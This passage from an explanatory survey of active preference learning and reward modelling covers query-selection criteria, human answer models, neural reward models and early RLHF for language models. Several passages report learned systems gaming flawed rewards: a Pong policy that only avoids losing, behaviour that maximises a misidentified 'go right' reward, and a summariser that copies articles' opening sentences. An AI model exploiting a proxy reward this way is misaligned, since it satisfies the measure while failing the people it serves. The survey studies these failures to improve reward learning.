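The method's main drawback is that the learner has to find the best trajectory for every reward function it considers. Wilde and colleagues prepared a sample of weights and trajectories in advance to address this. For a robot arm with many joints, finding the best trajectory for even one reward function can be slow.

Lindner and colleagues took a related approach in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their learner first builds a small set of candidate policies, each of which could be the best given what it knows so far. It then asks the question that gives the most information about the differences in total reward between them. In the example, the candidates are the fast and slow drives, and the second column of the table measures the information about which is better.

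This criterion also ignores rewards that every candidate collects equally. If all the plausible routes pass the same shop, it doesn't matter how much the passenger enjoys seeing it. The method makes no assumption about the form of the questions, so a person could, for instance, rate a single state instead of comparing options.

### Choosing questions for where the reward will be used

Regret and Lindner's criterion both aim to find the best behaviour. Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide what the learned reward function has to get right. The designer supplies a function f that measures how well two reward functions agree, and the learner looks for the question Q with the highest value of

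$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,\,w'}\left[f(R_w, R_{w'})\right]$$

Here q is the answer, and w and w′ are two sets of weights drawn from the posterior after that answer. The learner doesn't know the true reward function, so it chooses questions to make the plausible ones agree with each other. Once they agree on everything f measures, more questions are of no use. If f checks whether two passengers share a favourite drive, the result is the last column of the table.

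Sampling from a new posterior for every possible question and answer would take too long. Ellis and colleagues showed that the learner can instead sample once from its current posterior and weight each pair of reward functions by the probability that both would lead to that answer.

Ordinary information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of the weights. The experiments used three other versions of f, which compare two reward functions by the answers they predict, by the relative rewards they give to a set of trajectories, or by a published distance that ignores scale and potential shaping.

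The designer can also apply f to a different setting from the one in the questions. The experiments tested this in three ways, with a program giving the answers:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the setting where the reward would be used.
- In a simulation of a robot that feeds a patient, the learner asked about one model of robot arm and used the reward on another. It had to learn where the person wanted the spoon.
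- In a test with online comments, the learner asked about the quality of answers to veterinary questions and then had to judge answers about philosophy.

The new criterion beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. But it used examples from the second setting and information gain did not, so the results show the value of knowing where the reward will be used. A designer who guesses wrong may benefit much less. The comparison also left out random questions. The comments were real, but the researchers simulated the preferences by making up 50 sets of weights on features such as sentiment and reading difficulty.

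On the comments, the version of the criterion designed to predict answers also did best on the measure of relative rewards, falling behind only in the early questions. In theory, each version should do best on the measure it was designed for. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may occur because the learner looks only one question ahead.

### When the weights themselves matter

Designers often can't list the situations a machine will face. This makes it more useful to learn the weights, because accurate weights apply in any situation where the features still capture what people care about.

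In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) asked when such learning is possible. They distinguished predicting a person's answers to new comparisons from recovering the weights. A passive learner receives comparisons drawn at random from a distribution, while an active learner chooses them.

| Goal | Passive learner | Active learner |
|---|---|---|
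| Predict answers to new comparisons from the same source | Efficient, even with some kinds of noise | Efficient |
| Recover the weights | Impossible for many sources, even if every answer is correct | Efficient, with or without noise |

A passive learner can succeed at the first goal and fail at the second. Suppose it only sees a traveller choose between a slow train and one that is an hour faster and costs €10 more. If the traveller always takes the fast train, the learner can predict all their future answers to such questions. But the hour could be worth €11 or €40 to them, and more answers of the same kind wouldn't narrow this down. An active learner can narrow it down by offering the hour for €25.

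In this example, the passive learner never reaches the goal, so choosing questions does much more than reduce the number of answers needed. The active learner succeeds because it can ask about a price that wasn't in the data. If it had to pick from a pool in which every fast train costs €10 more, it would never reach the goal either.

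## What people can answer about trajectories, from 2018

An active learner can find out how much a traveller would pay to save an hour by offering a faster trip at the right price, but only if the traveller can answer the question. This is easy with train tickets, because the options differ in price and travel time, and the traveller can read both numbers.

Trajectories are harder to judge, partly because they unfold in time. The usual model adds up each feature over the clip, so a viewer has to weigh every moment to answer as the model predicts. Suppose that in one five-second clip, the car stays at a distance of 0.5 from the next car. In another, it stays at 0.8 for four seconds and drops to 0.1 for one. The totals are 2.5 and 3.3, so the model predicts that someone who cares only about distance will prefer the second clip, but a viewer who remembers the close call may well prefer the first.

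The clips also tend to differ in several features at once. Viewers don't get a list of these differences, so they may not notice, for example, that one car ended up slightly closer to the kerb.

### Total reward or distance from the best choice

Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about what people are judging when they compare two clips. The usual answer model assumes that they compare total reward, R, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula:

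$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip leads. In their model, people compare the *regret* of each clip, which is how far it falls short of the best the machine could have done. When chance plays no role, the regret is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V(\text{start}) - \left[R(A) + V(\text{end})\right]$$

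where V is the most reward that the machine could still collect from a given state onwards. The probability of each answer is then

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

Suppose a robot is five steps from a door and loses one point for every step until it gets there. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the door, and another shows it taking two steps away.

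| Clip | Total reward | V at the start | V at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the door | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the door | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The total-reward model predicts that answers will split evenly, while the regret model predicts that 98% will favour the robot that approaches the door. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. A second car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first car has the higher total reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

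If both clips start from the same state, as in the 2017 driving questions, the models differ only in how they treat the end of the clip. If both clips also run until the task is over, the two models agree because no future reward remains. The difference between the models therefore matters most for short clips. The regret model is also unaffected by potential shaping, such as a bonus for each kilometre of progress, because the resulting change in V exactly cancels the bonus.

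When chance plays a role, the regret model removes the effect of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

The evidence for regret is partly theoretical. If people answer by regret, a learner with unlimited answers about every pair of clips can identify a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. If people answer by total reward, this isn't guaranteed in some cases, such as when they never make mistakes or when each clip shows only a single step.

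Knox and colleagues also collected people's choices between clips in a grid world, a simulation in which everything moves between squares. The regret model predicted these choices better, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce behaviour closer to what people wanted. But the regret model assumes that viewers can recognize the best course of action, which is probably easier for trained participants in a grid world than for a passenger watching traffic. It also takes more computation, because it requires finding the best possible behaviour under every candidate reward function, so the researchers used an approximation.

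### Why the wrong model can still work

Learners that assume people judge total reward have worked well, which seems odd if people judge regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A learner that wrongly makes this assumption ends up learning how much each action loses compared with the best action in the same state. In the door example, a step towards the door scores 0 and a step away scores −2. A learner that treats these scores as rewards will still choose the best actions.

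This depends on the best action in every state scoring exactly zero. If errors raise the scores slightly, so that a lap of four steps earns 0.4 points, a robot may score higher by walking in circles than by reaching the door. The experiments with learned scores used a program that answered by regret, so they show what happens if people answer that way but don't test whether people actually do.

The scores also depend on what a particular machine can do, so an action that scores zero for a car could be a terrible one for a loaded truck. A learner that mistakes these scores for a reward function may therefore learn something that doesn't carry over to other machines. The explanation also assumes that the learner can represent the scores. If a weighted sum of four driving features can't, which is possible, using the wrong model of how people answer could distort the weights.

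### Asking which feature mattered

Instead of only modelling the answers differently, a learner can ask for more than a choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, from 2018, the learner follows each comparison with a *feature query*, which asks which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. The probability that they name feature f is

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_f\, |\psi_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, w_i\, |\psi_i|}}$$

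Here ψ_f is the difference between the two clips on feature f, w_f is the feature's weight, and β measures how reliably people answer. People are therefore most likely to name a feature they care about and that differs a lot between the clips.

A feature query helps most when the preferred clip is better in more than one way. Suppose someone rejects a fast clip in favour of one that keeps a greater distance and stays closer to the centre of the lane. Their choice shows that these two advantages together outweigh speed, and the feature query shows which of the two mattered more.

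When only two features differ, the second answer may add very little. If someone prefers a clip where the car hangs back to one where it overtakes closely, only distance could have attracted them. But the method treats the two answers as independent, so it may count the same evidence twice. With β = 1, the choice alone raises the probability of the cautious hypothesis from 50% to 69%, and then naming distance raises it to 84%.

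A pilot study with a few people suggested that feature queries also made comparisons more reliable. The estimated reliability was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with feature queries. If one clip's reward is higher by 0.5, these values mean that people pick the better clip 69% of the time with comparisons alone and 94% of the time with feature queries. However, the learner that asked about features tended to choose pairs of clips that differed in only a few features, which probably made them easier to compare.

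In the main study, ten people answered 20 questions of each type about driving. They then compared the two methods' cars in ten new situations and chose the one trained with feature queries 74% of the time. They judged by their own taste, so this is direct evidence that the method learned more about what they wanted. But each feature query required an extra answer, and the study did not test whether spending that effort on more comparisons would have worked as well. The method also requires features that people can understand.

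Simulations in the same paper showed that a more realistic answer model can make learning worse. Letting people skip a feature query when they were unsure improved learning, but learning got much worse when the learner also took skipping into account in choosing its questions. In one example, the learner gave weights close to the true ones a probability of at least 0.8 without this change and 0.23 with it. The researchers suspect that volume removal interacts badly with the more realistic model.

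### Scales, rankings and demonstrations

People can also say how strongly they prefer one clip, as users of the hearing-aid app do. Suppose clip A has the higher reward under two hypotheses, by 0.5 under the first and by 3 under the second. A person is likely to choose A under either (62% and 95%), but "slightly better" would be evidence for the first hypothesis and "much better" for the second. This works only if a person's "much better" means roughly the same from one question to the next. Differences in how people use the scale, which were a problem with the painting specialists, matter less if the goal is to learn only one person's reward function.

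A ranking provides more information without needing a scale. Three trajectories can be ranked in six ways, so the answer carries up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 for picking the best of three and 2.3 for picking the best of five. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five.

The DemPref method starts with a demonstration and then asks the person to compare trajectories. In one version, the first question includes the demonstration as an option. Whichever trajectory the person likes best becomes an option in the next question, so there is always at least one reasonable choice. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In that case, ten of these questions did as well on the driving task as far more than 25 ordinary ones.

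The robot arm study with 15 people used a simpler version without this feature. Each person trained the arm in two ways: with a demonstration and comparisons, and with five demonstrations alone. They significantly preferred the training process with comparisons and the robot it produced. However, they did not find that process significantly easier, perhaps because of the long wait for each question. Nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show how much the demonstration helped.

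The researchers also told participants that the arm should get close to the goal, avoid a block and stay low. This makes the results easier to judge, but it means participants already knew which features mattered. Someone choosing how their own car should drive may have to work that out while watching the clips.

### Designing the scene as well

*CRED* (2026) tries to make trajectories easier to compare by choosing both the trajectories and the scene in which they take place. For a given scene, the learner samples several sets of weights from its posterior, computes the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair with the highest information gain. To choose the scene, it fits a Gaussian process to the scores of the scenes it has tried and looks for one that could score higher.

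For example, a delivery robot may have to choose between a short route on asphalt and a longer one on concrete. If the current map has no such choice, the learner can change the surface of a road in the simulation. The same method worked when the learner moved objects on a table or changed the wind around a spacecraft.

Twenty-five people tested the method and two alternatives on two tasks, answering six questions per task for each method. One alternative chose from random trajectories in random scenes. The other used a single scene and compared behaviours based on the learner's current best guess. The table shows median results, with accuracy measured as the correlation between learned and true rewards.

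| | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, carrying coffee across a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivering food by road | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were significant except its higher accuracy than the random method on the table task. In simulation, the random method had done at least as well as CRED on the delivery task. The random method's trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, so they were more varied but harder for people to interpret. Simulated answers are computed from the features and don't depend on how easy a trajectory is to interpret, so a simulation can favour questions that people find confusing.

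Participants saw each trajectory as arrows drawn on a picture of the scene, so their ease ratings are little evidence of how easy the questions would be to answer after watching the robot move. They could look at both paths for as long as they liked and didn't have to remember the motion. Arrows may be a good way to ask about routes, but they are less suitable for asking how smoothly a car brakes.

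The researchers also told participants what to prefer. On the table task, the goal was to keep the coffee away from electronics. The reward function used as ground truth also penalized long paths, half as heavily as passing over electronics, so a participant who felt differently about long paths would have made the learner look less accurate. The study therefore tests whether people can convey a goal they have been given, with some details filled in by the researchers, and not whether the method discovers what they want.

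### Pairs that are too alike or too different

Information gain avoids pairs that are too similar, because people answer those almost at random. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when two options are too different, because they lose any common ground for comparison. In their *confidence-aware* model, each person has an ideal point, and an option becomes harder to judge the further it is from that point. If the squared distances from the ideal are d_A and d_B, then

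$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma_0 \sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}$$

where σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Suppose a listener's ideal treble setting is +1 dB, and the learner's best guess is 0 dB. The table shows how often the listener would pick the better of two settings on either side of that guess, with σ₀ = 0.5. The usual model in the table leaves out the denominator.

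| Settings compared | Usual model | Confidence-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 dB and +0.1 dB | 60% | 63% |
| −1 dB and +1 dB | 98% | 88% |
| −10 dB and +10 dB | Almost 100% | 63% |

The usual model favours the widest pair, while the confidence-aware model favours the middle one. The widest pair is hard to compare in this model because both settings are far from the ideal. Comparing +1 dB with −10 dB would be easy, although those settings are also very different.

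The learner, Info-Synth, constructs its pairs directly. It centres each pair on its current estimate and places the two options along the direction of greatest uncertainty, much as the polyhedral method cuts across the longest axis. It then searches for the best distance between the options, which tends to shrink as uncertainty falls.

None of the experiments tested whether people find very different options harder to compare. In tests on made-up data, the method did better than random questions and an earlier synthesis method, but the researchers note that the earlier method was designed for a different answer model. The researchers also used recorded choices between text summaries, where Info-Synth chose from a fixed set of pairs almost as well as a full search, in less time.

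In the third test, Nadagouda and colleagues tuned a controller for a simulated robot that had to follow a path. They replaced the engineer with a program that compared how far each trajectory strayed. The program became more reliable as the difference grew, so it didn't have the trouble comparing very different options that Info-Synth's model of how people answer is meant to address. Info-Synth did best in this test, which supports its way of constructing questions but not that model.

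### Telling people what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses the problem of viewers overlooking a feature. The robot first learns from demonstrations and sorts the features into those the person demonstrated well, those they neglected, and those that don't matter for the task. It then adjusts its prior, keeping what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, starting over on the neglected ones, and assuming the rest have weights near zero. Because it chooses questions by information gain, it then asks mostly about the neglected features.

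The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. In the answer model, each feature gets its own reliability β, which is zero for any feature the person has been asked to ignore:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \beta_i w_i \psi_i}}$$

Focusing on one feature can hide how people weigh it against others. If the learner asks people to consider only speed, the hurried driver and the cautious driver from the earlier example will both usually pick the overtaking clip (77% and 60% of the time, with β = 1). Their answers show that they like speed but reveal little about how much distance they would give up for it. In simulations with one neglected feature, these explanations helped at first, but performance declined after more questions because the learner wasn't finding out how to balance that feature against the others.

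Across 20 simulated settings, the adjusted prior without explanations improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary active learning from the same demonstrations.

Twelve people then tried the ordinary and adjusted priors, each with and without explanations. They answered ten questions for each of two neglected features. Both the adjusted prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Participants also found questions with explanations easier and less work. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, or significantly prefer the methods with explanations. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

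The researchers also told these participants the four objectives in advance, including keeping the cup upright and staying away from a laptop, and showed them three good trajectories. The robot received the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens if it directs people's attention to the wrong features. That mistake could badly mislead the learner, which would treat people's silence about the other features as deliberate.

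The researchers also compared the workload with that of 12 people from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was much lower for comparisons (3.8 against 31.7). Without physical demand, the difference in workload was small and not significant (20.1 against 22.7), so there was no clear evidence that comparisons were mentally easier.

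## Reward functions as neural networks, from 2017

Telling people which features to look at helps only if the designer has listed the right ones. Such a list is hard even to start for a robot with dozens of moving parts or a video game made of pixels. From 2017, researchers replaced the list with a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in the raw state, such as joint positions or the image on the screen, and outputs a reward for that moment.

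Using a neural network as the reward function makes the hypothesis space far larger. A small network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 adjustable weights, compared with four or seven in the driving studies. The effect of each weight depends on the others, and many combinations produce nearly the same rewards. The random walk that sampled the posterior for driving rewards is far too slow here. Ordinary training finds only one network that fits the answers, but calculating information gain also requires the other reward functions that fit equally well.

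### Three networks instead of a posterior

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to teach simulated robots to move and a program to play Atari video games. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

1. A policy acted in the simulation, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
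2. The system cut pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from this behaviour and asked a person which was better.
3. Training adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

The answer model was Bradley-Terry applied to the total reward of each clip, with an assumed 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability of an answer therefore never exceeds 95%, which limits the effect of an accidental button press.

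With 700 human answers per task, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers per game, were mixed. The system matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers in under an hour, without writing a reward function for them.

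Contractors took three to five seconds per question. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. So even a perfect way of choosing questions could not have saved much money on these tasks. Choosing questions well would matter more if the answers had to come from surgeons, or from one user with limited patience.

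To choose questions, the system trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and asked the person about the pairs where the predictions varied most. This criterion is called *ensemble disagreement*. The table compares it with two other criteria for three possible pairs.

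| Chance of choosing the first clip, according to each network | Disagreement (variance) | Entropy of the average prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.11 | 1 bit | 0.35 bits |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |

The first row could describe two identical clips. Disagreement gives that pair a score of zero, so it avoids the main flaw of volume removal. Entropy, which later systems also used, has the same flaw as volume removal.

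Despite this, choosing questions by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. A program gave all the answers in this test and always preferred the clip with more reward, so human confusion about the chosen clips can't have been the cause.

### Why disagreement can mislead

Three networks are a very small sample of the reward functions that fit the answers. Suppose half of those functions strongly favour the first clip in a pair and half strongly favour the second. Three networks drawn at random would all favour the same clip a quarter of the time. Their agreement would then give no reason to ask about the pair, even though the answers so far don't show which clip is better. With five networks, this would happen about 6% of the time.

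Real ensembles are probably worse than random draws, because the networks have the same design and learn from mostly the same answers. If one network mistakes a robot's forward lean for progress, the others may well do the same, and their agreement then shows only that they learn in similar ways.

When the networks disagree, it may be because the clip is unlike anything the policy will do again. The most uncertain pictures in the materials experiment may have been unhelpful for a similar reason. Christiano and colleagues call their criterion a crude approximation and say that a learner should ideally value a question by how much it expects the answer to improve its behaviour.

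### Questions that depend on the policy

All the clips come from the policy, and the policy changes as the reward model learns. At first the robot mostly twitches, so no choice of clips can reveal how someone wants it to run. Later, the policy reaches situations that the early answers didn't cover, and the reward model may be badly wrong there.

Christiano and colleagues tested asking all the questions at the beginning of training. In the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part. Asking questions throughout training helps because the person can see the odd behaviour and reject it.

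Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two changes to this process. First, the robot explores before anyone answers a question. During this phase, it gets a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

Here s is the current state and s_k is the kth closest state in the robot's stored experience. By the time the questions start, the robot can show the person a variety of movements.

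The second change lets the robot reuse old experience. Christiano's system used reinforcement learning methods that learn only from recent behaviour, because rewards recorded earlier go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE stores all its experience and recalculates the rewards after each update.

With 1,400 answers from a program, PEBBLE matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method didn't match its own counterpart trained with the true reward, even with at least as many answers. Both of PEBBLE's changes helped in tests on a four-legged robot, and neither concerns which pair of clips to pick.

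Picking uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot but not on the two simpler tasks. A two-legged robot learned to walk on both legs from 200 comparisons answered by the researchers themselves. The standard hand-written reward had given top scores to a robot that used only one leg.

### Teachers who make mistakes

In most of these experiments, the teacher was a program that never made a mistake. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with less reliable simulated teachers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another chooses randomly, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry model. Others skip a question if both clips are bad, or call two similar clips equal. A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, so a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last moment.

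PEBBLE and the 2017 method both did fairly well with teachers who skipped questions or called clips equal. On the four-legged robot, these teachers were even more useful than one who always picked a winner. The methods often performed poorly with the two teachers who could give wrong answers. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a network less certain of each answer, didn't fix this.

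Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which pairs of clips to ask about for the four-legged robot. Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy made the robot perform better than choosing them at random, whereas choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did not. The uncertain pairs led to more "equal" answers, but these are still useful because they train the reward model to give similar rewards to two clips it might have scored differently.

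### Learning about behaviour the robot has given up

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that even questions that improve the reward model may not improve the policy. Suppose a robot has learned to walk and is deciding between two gaits. Its reward model gives a 60% chance that the person prefers the first gait, and a 50% chance that the person prefers the first of two ways of falling over. A learner that picks the question with the most uncertain answer asks about the falls (1 bit of entropy, against 0.97 for the gaits), although the robot no longer falls and the answer would not help it choose a gait.

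Hu and colleagues therefore match the questions to the current policy, and also change how the robot reuses its past experience. They report that this substantially reduces both the human answers and the practice needed. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) describe DUO, a method that also favours clips close to the current policy, along with informative and varied ones.

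This approach gives the reward model no information about behaviour the robot doesn't currently show. That does little harm while people are still being asked questions, because any new behaviour will appear in the clips. It could be a problem if someone later uses the finished reward model to train a different robot.

### Reaching a trajectory before asking about it

The 2017 driving method could construct almost any trajectory because it had a model of how the cars moved. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out that a learner without such a model can't freely choose which trajectories to show and has to reach them through exploration. For example, a robot must learn to do both a high backflip and a low one before it can ask which someone prefers.

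Many methods with theoretical guarantees explore by searching for the policies whose comparison would be most informative. That search is computationally intractable even with few states. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead have the learner draw a set of reward weights at random from around its current estimate, varying them most in the directions where the estimate is least certain. The learner trains a policy for those weights, and the person compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

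They prove a bound on the average regret per round that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy for any weights, which is hard to guarantee for a complex robot. A second version collects several pairs of trajectories and requests preferences only for the most informative ones.

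Their reward function is a weighted sum of known features. The need to explore therefore comes from the questions, and would remain even if the reward had only four weights.

### Fitting the answers and rewarding the wrong thing

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example of learning the wrong goal from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, and programs learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Those programs had the true reward, but a reward model can make the same mistake. If the clip that people prefer always gets closer to the coin and goes further right, "get the coin" and "go right" predict every answer equally well, and more answers of the same kind can't show which goal people meant.

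A comparison with the coin on the left would show whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for going right, but the learner can't request one if the game never puts the coin there. Even if it could, disagreement between the networks might not lead the learner to choose that comparison, because all three would predict the same preference if they had all learned "go right".

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied such failures systematically. The failures got worse when the network could rely on irrelevant features, when the stated preferences contained errors, and when the reward model had access to only part of the state. A policy that maximized a mistaken reward tended to move away from the behaviour in the training data, towards behaviour for which the predicted reward was high but the true reward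 was low. The molecule-design program at Novartis failed in a similar way.

A network that takes the whole image as input can therefore base its reward on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the sky, that a weighted sum of hand-chosen features like speed and distance leaves out.

### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) try to give a neural network something closer to a real posterior. Their method, PreferenceEKF, uses an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool in robotics for estimating a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, predicts the next measurement, and corrects the estimate according to how far off the prediction was. Here the hidden quantities are the weights of the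 reward model, and each answer is a measurement.

The filter has to record how the uncertainty about each weight relates to the uncertainty about every other. For 5,377 weights, that takes a table with about 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF avoids this by allowing the weights to vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries. It works as follows:

1. It trains a network in the ordinary way on eight answered comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way.
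2. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the main directions in which the snapshots differ.
3. It describes each possible reward model by 200 numbers, z, which specify how far to move in each direction from the last snapshot θ\*. The full set of weights is θ = Az + θ\*, where the columns of A are the directions.
4. It starts with a normal distribution for z, centred on zero.
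5. It draws 100 values of z from this distribution, turns each into a full network, and uses their predictions to find the pair of clips with the highest information gain.
6. It updates the distribution with the person's answer and returns to step 5.

If z were a single number with best guess μ and variance Σ, the update would be

$$\mu_{new} = \mu + K\,(y - \hat{y}), \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma H}{H^2 \Sigma + V}$$

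Here y is 1 if the person picks the first clip and 0 otherwise, ŷ is the predicted probability that they pick it, H is how fast that probability changes with z, and V is the assumed noise in the answers.

Suppose μ is 0, Σ and V are both 0.07 (the values used in the experiments), and the first clip's reward exceeds the second's by 4z. The predicted probability is then 50%, H is 1 and K is 0.5. If the person picks the first clip, the best guess rises to 0.25 and the variance halves. The filter would now predict the same choice with a probability of 73%. If it had already expected the answer with a probability of 95%, the guess would have moved by only about 0.01. (The actual method refines this approximation several times per answer, which changes the numbers somewhat.)

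The distribution summarizes all the earlier answers, so the filter never has to go through them again. The other methods that Zhou and Biyik tested retrain on all the answers each time. PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks.

The 200 directions share a limitation with hand-chosen features. If no combination of the directions produces the right reward function, no answer can lead the learner to it. But training finds the directions, so nobody has to think of them.

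### Chosen and random questions compared

Zhou and Biyik compared five methods on 12 simulated tasks, including running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each learner started with eight answers and asked 60 more questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program answered the questions, getting roughly 5–15% wrong. The score measures how well, and how early, the learner predicted answers to other questions.

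| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Gain from chosen over random questions | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | A normal distribution over 200 directions | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | Five separate networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 |
| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 |
| Laplace | A normal distribution fitted around one trained network | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 |
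| Last-layer MCMC | A random walk over the weights in the last layer | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 |

PreferenceEKF significantly beat every method except last-layer MCMC, which took over 40 times as long. But choosing the questions instead of asking random ones did not significantly improve its score. Based on the differences in the table, PreferenceEKF with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. How the learner handled its answers mattered more than which questions it asked, as in the mini-golf study.

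PreferenceEKF's lead may come partly from a better starting point. Before the 60 questions began, it often already predicted answers much better than the other methods, possibly because it fitted the first eight answers less closely.

The comparison also supports the doubts about using disagreement to choose questions. For both PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC, choosing questions by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain worked no better than choosing them at random.

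Zhou and Biyik then used the reward models to train policies from recorded behaviour. The policies controlled the simulated robots about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model, even though the methods differed greatly in how well their models predicted answers. Because all the clips came from fixed recordings, the experiments avoided the problem of questions that depend on a changing policy.

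A final test replaced the program's answers with preferences that other researchers had collected from a crowd of people. No method predicted these well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the people wanted different things, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. The mini-golf results fit that explanation, because each person trained their own model and choosing the questions helped. But mini-golf involved only the speed and angle of a shot, so those results don't show that chosen questions would help one person train a neural network.

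## Comparisons of language-model answers, from 2018

A *language model* is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Given a *prompt*, such as a question or an instruction, it can write many different answers for a person to compare. It can produce new answers very easily, whereas a robot has to obey the laws of physics and often has to practise a movement before showing it. The learner has to decide which answers are worth a person's time. It can choose the prompt, the pair of answers, or both.

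Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, then use that model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. This method, which Christiano and colleagues also used with simulated robots, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer, which turns a list of numbers describing the prompt and the answer into a score.

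Those numbers act as features, and there are thousands of them. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, compared with four or seven in the driving studies. If the features stay fixed, learning the reward is the same kind of problem as learning what a traveller wants from a train ticket, only much larger. Finding the direction of 4,096 weights to within 5° would take more than 14,000 perfect answers, by the calculation that gave 13 for four driving features. (A learner can often predict people's choices without knowing every weight that precisely.)

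People also take longer to judge texts than short clips. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assume that comparing two summaries of a document takes five minutes, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work. They also describe a project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries but produced a model that copied the first few sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed the time pressure that people were under when comparing summaries, since copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Choosing comparisons actively could reduce the number needed, so that people could take more care over each one.

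### Summaries for one reader

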